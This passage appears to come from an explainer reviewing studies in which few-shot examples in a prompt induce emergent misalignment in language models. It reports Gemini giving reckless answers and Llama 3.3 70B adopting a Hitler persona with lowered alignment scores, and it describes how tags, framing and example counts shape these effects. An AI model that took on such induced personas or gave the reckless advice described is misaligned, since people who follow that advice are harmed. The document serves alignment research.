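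Adding examples didn't always increase the effect. In one test with Gemini, the misalignment rate was about 40% with two to eight finance demonstrations, 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The simple log-odds formula predicts the opposite, because each consistent example should strengthen the effect. But the test used only one set of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular answers added or to the length of the prompt. A long run of reckless answers may also make the problem easier for a model to detect.

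### Harmless facts and role-play

Examples can have a similar effect without containing any bad advice. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used prompts containing questions and first-person answers that gave harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler. Its alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its alignment fell less than Llama's on the five main test questions.

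The rise followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. No persona appeared with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds. The researchers suggest that the examples must point to a character already well represented in the model's training text. Telephone cases that all show a careless clerk might do this, but a mixture of unrelated errors might not.

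Tags could limit when the model adopted the persona. When the prompt mixed tagged facts about Hitler with ordinary, untagged assistant answers, the model took on his identity mainly if the new question was also tagged. An operator might be able to use tags to separate examples that serve different purposes in the same prompt.

In a reply to a reader, the researchers describe the effect of such examples as largely role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives some evidence for that view. The study used probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Biographical examples in the prompt changed what the model asserted but had little effect on the probes' estimates. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, it moved the estimates for false claims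 about historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one.

This suggests that examples in a prompt may change a model less deeply than training does, but the study didn't test prompts containing harmful advice. Li and colleagues also found a difference between training and prompting. After harmful fine-tuning, a model's answers were usually worse when the question produced activations more similar to those from the training data. Models that took on an evil persona from a prompt didn't show this pattern. Reckless advice is just as harmful to someone who follows it, whether or not the model was playing a role.

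Presentation matters in training too. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same material as computer code, training on it caused about half as much misalignment as training on the advice version.

### Whether good examples spread too

If bad examples can make a model worse on other subjects, good ones might make it better. No known experiment tests this cleanly with good examples alone. The safe documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment couldn't show an improvement, because Gemini gave no misaligned answers whether or not it was asked to continue the documents' style.

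Some evidence comes from training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved its behaviour across different areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice or code caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on matching good material didn't. The finding about good material shows only that it did no harm. Both studies also changed the model's weights, which examples in a prompt don't do.

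Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written from one of six beliefs about the self, which were being worthy, lovable or capable, and their three opposites. Training on one belief also changed how the models explained events and coped with problems. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to react as if they were capable, even on questions that both could answer correctly.

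The researchers then tried to produce the beliefs through the prompt, using a one-sentence statement, a description of a persona, or the description with 8 to 32 of the example reactions. The most effective prompt for each model moved its choices on other kinds of question toward the belief by 7 to 21 percentage points. But every prompt with examples also contained the description, which names some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures. When the researchers controlled for how closely the answer options resembled the training reactions, the effect of the description alone disappeared. The experiment therefore can't establish that positive examples affect other kinds of question without the description. Choosing answers that express a feeling of capability is also different from making good decisions.

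Framing had a weaker effect in the training experiments than in Liu and colleagues' prompts. Training Llama-3.1-8B on reactions written as its own replies shifted its choices by 22 points. The same sentences shifted them by 16.5 points when presented as another person's thoughts and by 11 points when presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. A change of format that nearly eliminates an effect in the prompt may therefore only halve it in training.

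In another partial test, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt, such as "As an AI, I don't wear glasses." These examples recovered 68% of the alignment that the model had lost on unrelated questions after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes. Harmless examples can evidently improve answers on other subjects when training has damaged the model. Here, though, they probably just returned it to its usual role, which is a smaller achievement than making a normal assistant more careful.

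Good examples should have less effect than bad ones, for a statistical reason. Suppose an ordinary assistant makes a certain careful decision with probability 0.95, and an exceptionally careful one makes it with probability 0.99. Each example of that decision multiplies the odds that the assistant is the exceptionally careful one by only 1.04, and eight examples multiply them by 1.4. An ordinary assistant is already likely to make good decisions, so they carry little information about the assistant's character. Good decisions in harder cases, where an ordinary assistant would often go wrong, should have a stronger effect.

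To test this, the telephone company would need a second task on which its assistant could improve. Suppose that, with no cases in the prompt, the assistant mentions the cancellation fee in 60% of calls about a new contract. The company could add ten difficult disclosure cases that staff had decided carefully, and see whether the figure rises. It should compare the result with that from ten routine cases of the same length, in case any set of company records would raise the figure. It could then present the careful cases as documents instead of demonstrations. If the assistant mentions the fee more often only after demonstrations, framing would matter for good examples as it does for bad ones.
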